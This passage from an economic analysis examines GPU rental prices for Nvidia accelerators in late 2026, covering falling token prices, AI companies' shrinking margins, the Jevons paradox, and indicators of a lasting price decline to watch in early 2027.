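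EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports another explanation from Musk, who said that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for large clusters with fast connections. This is plausible, since a company can't train a large model on small clusters scattered across several cities. But SpaceX sells large clusters, so Musk gains if customers believe they are scarce.

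In early December he also said that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s that were already running. It would use them to serve its Grok model and keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. That suggests real demand, but it is odd that SpaceX was offering small Blackwell clusters to others when it could run Grok on them itself. Renting would make sense if other owners charge less than $10–12 an hour or if SpaceX's own spare machines are unsuitable.

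Ornn's head of markets called the dip in on-demand rents a one-time decrease that came with the ban on remote access. The dates on Ornn's index only partly support this, because the B300's rent had already been falling for a month. Silicon Data's head of research said he had seen no evidence of an effect on demand in the company's indexes or in conversations with the industry. A few weeks is too short to be sure of the effect, especially if much of the returning capacity isn't available until 2027.

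SemiAnalysis also denies that demand has weakened. It says that for most of 2026 suppliers committed nearly all new capacity to contracts of up to five years, so there were few shorter deals and their prices were distorted. Customers can now order as many as 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate the price. If more capacity is being sold at lower prices, as SemiAnalysis reports, extra supply is the more likely cause, because a fall in demand would usually reduce both prices and the number of deals.

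Unsold servers don't necessarily mean weak demand either. Faisal reports that server makers were cutting prices and shortening delivery times while B200 rents were still at least twice break-even. At those rents, a lack of money or electricity is more likely to have held buyers back, and 财联社 mentions rising financing costs and data-centre bottlenecks among the reasons orders cooled.

### More tokens, but not much more money

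AI companies can pay high rents for long only if their own customers or their investors provide the money. EconoTimes reports that paid token use rose 79% from October to November, while the average price fell 39%. Multiplying the two gives:

1.79 × 0.61 = 1.09

Spending should therefore have grown by about 9%, and rounding can explain why the reported figure is 8%. In October spending had grown by 40%. EconoTimes doesn't name the source of its data. Part of the fall in the average price may reflect a shift to cheap models such as Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose use rose during the month.

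Falling token prices and rising rents both reduce AI companies' margins. Suppose a company sells $1.00 of tokens and spends 50 cents on renting accelerators. If its token price falls 39% and its rent rises 10.9%, it receives 61 cents for the same tokens and pays 55 cents in rent. Its margin before other costs falls from 50% to 9%. To keep the old margin, it would have to produce 1.8 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. The second row below uses Parekh's figures for Anthropic's token prices and B200 rents.

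| Period in 2026 | Token price | B200 rent | Increase in tokens per GPU-hour needed to keep the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November | −39% | +10.9% | 1.8 times |
| Late August to late November | −49% | +48% | 2.9 times |

These examples exaggerate the squeeze for most companies. Cheap models take less computing per token, and a company with an older contract doesn't pay the new rent. But a start-up that rents on demand and sells access to the same model as its competitors may face nearly the whole change.

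In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that providing AI already costs more than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is growing. Investors can cover the loss for a time, but they may be getting less willing. Faisal cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

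The usual reply is the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. If the same holds for AI, cheaper tokens will lead people to use so many more that total spending rises. For lower prices alone to cause this, the price elasticity of demand must be greater than one in absolute value.

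If lower prices caused all of the growth in use, November's figures imply an elasticity of about −1.2, which supports the argument. But AI use was already growing. If it would have risen 20% at unchanged prices, the elasticity is only about −0.8, and the price cuts reduced spending. The estimates by Demirer and colleagues and by Lisk also fall on both sides of −1, so the paradox may hold for some users and not for others.

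Other evidence so far mostly goes against the idea that cheaper tokens open up many new uses. Сизов reports that token use is growing more slowly on OpenRouter, and that spending has levelled off in data from Ramp, which tracks business expenses. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the most. Those companies should be among the first to find new uses if there were many.

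The slowdown still leaves room for growth. Spending that rises 8% a month grows to 2.5 times its starting level in a year. Growth of 40% a month would multiply it by 57, which could hardly last. Demand for accelerators can also grow faster than spending. If token use rises 79% and each GPU-hour produces 50% more tokens, companies need 19% more GPU-hours. Token revenue alone may not cover the cost of those hours.

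Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor with a large position in Anthropic, expects rents to reach hundreds of dollars an hour. He argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will create far more valuable work for accelerators, so investors are wrong to treat the shortage as an ordinary commodity cycle. His forecast depends mainly on what future models can do, so it could be right even if token spending is flat today, and November's prices are weak evidence for or against it.

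### What to watch in early 2027

A few weeks of falling prices would prove little. In May 2026 the H200's rent fell by about 40% in three weeks, from $7 to about $4 an hour, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*, but by 11 November it was $7.77 on Ornn's index. Some decline is also normal, since Silicon Data's forward curve already implied that the B200's price would fall by about 14% over the next year.

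The readings below would be better evidence of a lasting fall. The B200 threshold assumes the index moves in a straight line from its November spot price to the price the curve implied for a year later.

| Reading | Sign of a lasting fall |
|---|---|
| Silicon Data's B200 spot price | Below about $6.90 in March |
| SemiAnalysis' B300 and GB300 contract rates | Further falls every month through February |
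| Rents for connected clusters of more than 5,000 GPUs | Falling along with those for small clusters |
| SpaceX's 50,000 returned H200s | Empty, or rented for well under $5 |
| Anthropic's main contract with SpaceX | Notice given, with no larger replacement elsewhere |
| Prices of sublet capacity | Below what the tenants themselves pay |
| Monthly spending on tokens | Falling while growth in use slows |

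Rents for large clusters would be the most informative, because they would not fall just because small customers stopped paying a premium or a few start-ups sublet idle servers. If rents fell while more GPU-hours were sold, new supply would be the likely cause, and owners could still make money. Even at $6.90 an hour, a B200 would earn more than twice its illustrative break-even rent. If the number of GPU-hours sold fell too, weaker demand would probably be the cause, and owners could expect more tenants to give notice as soon as their contracts allowed.
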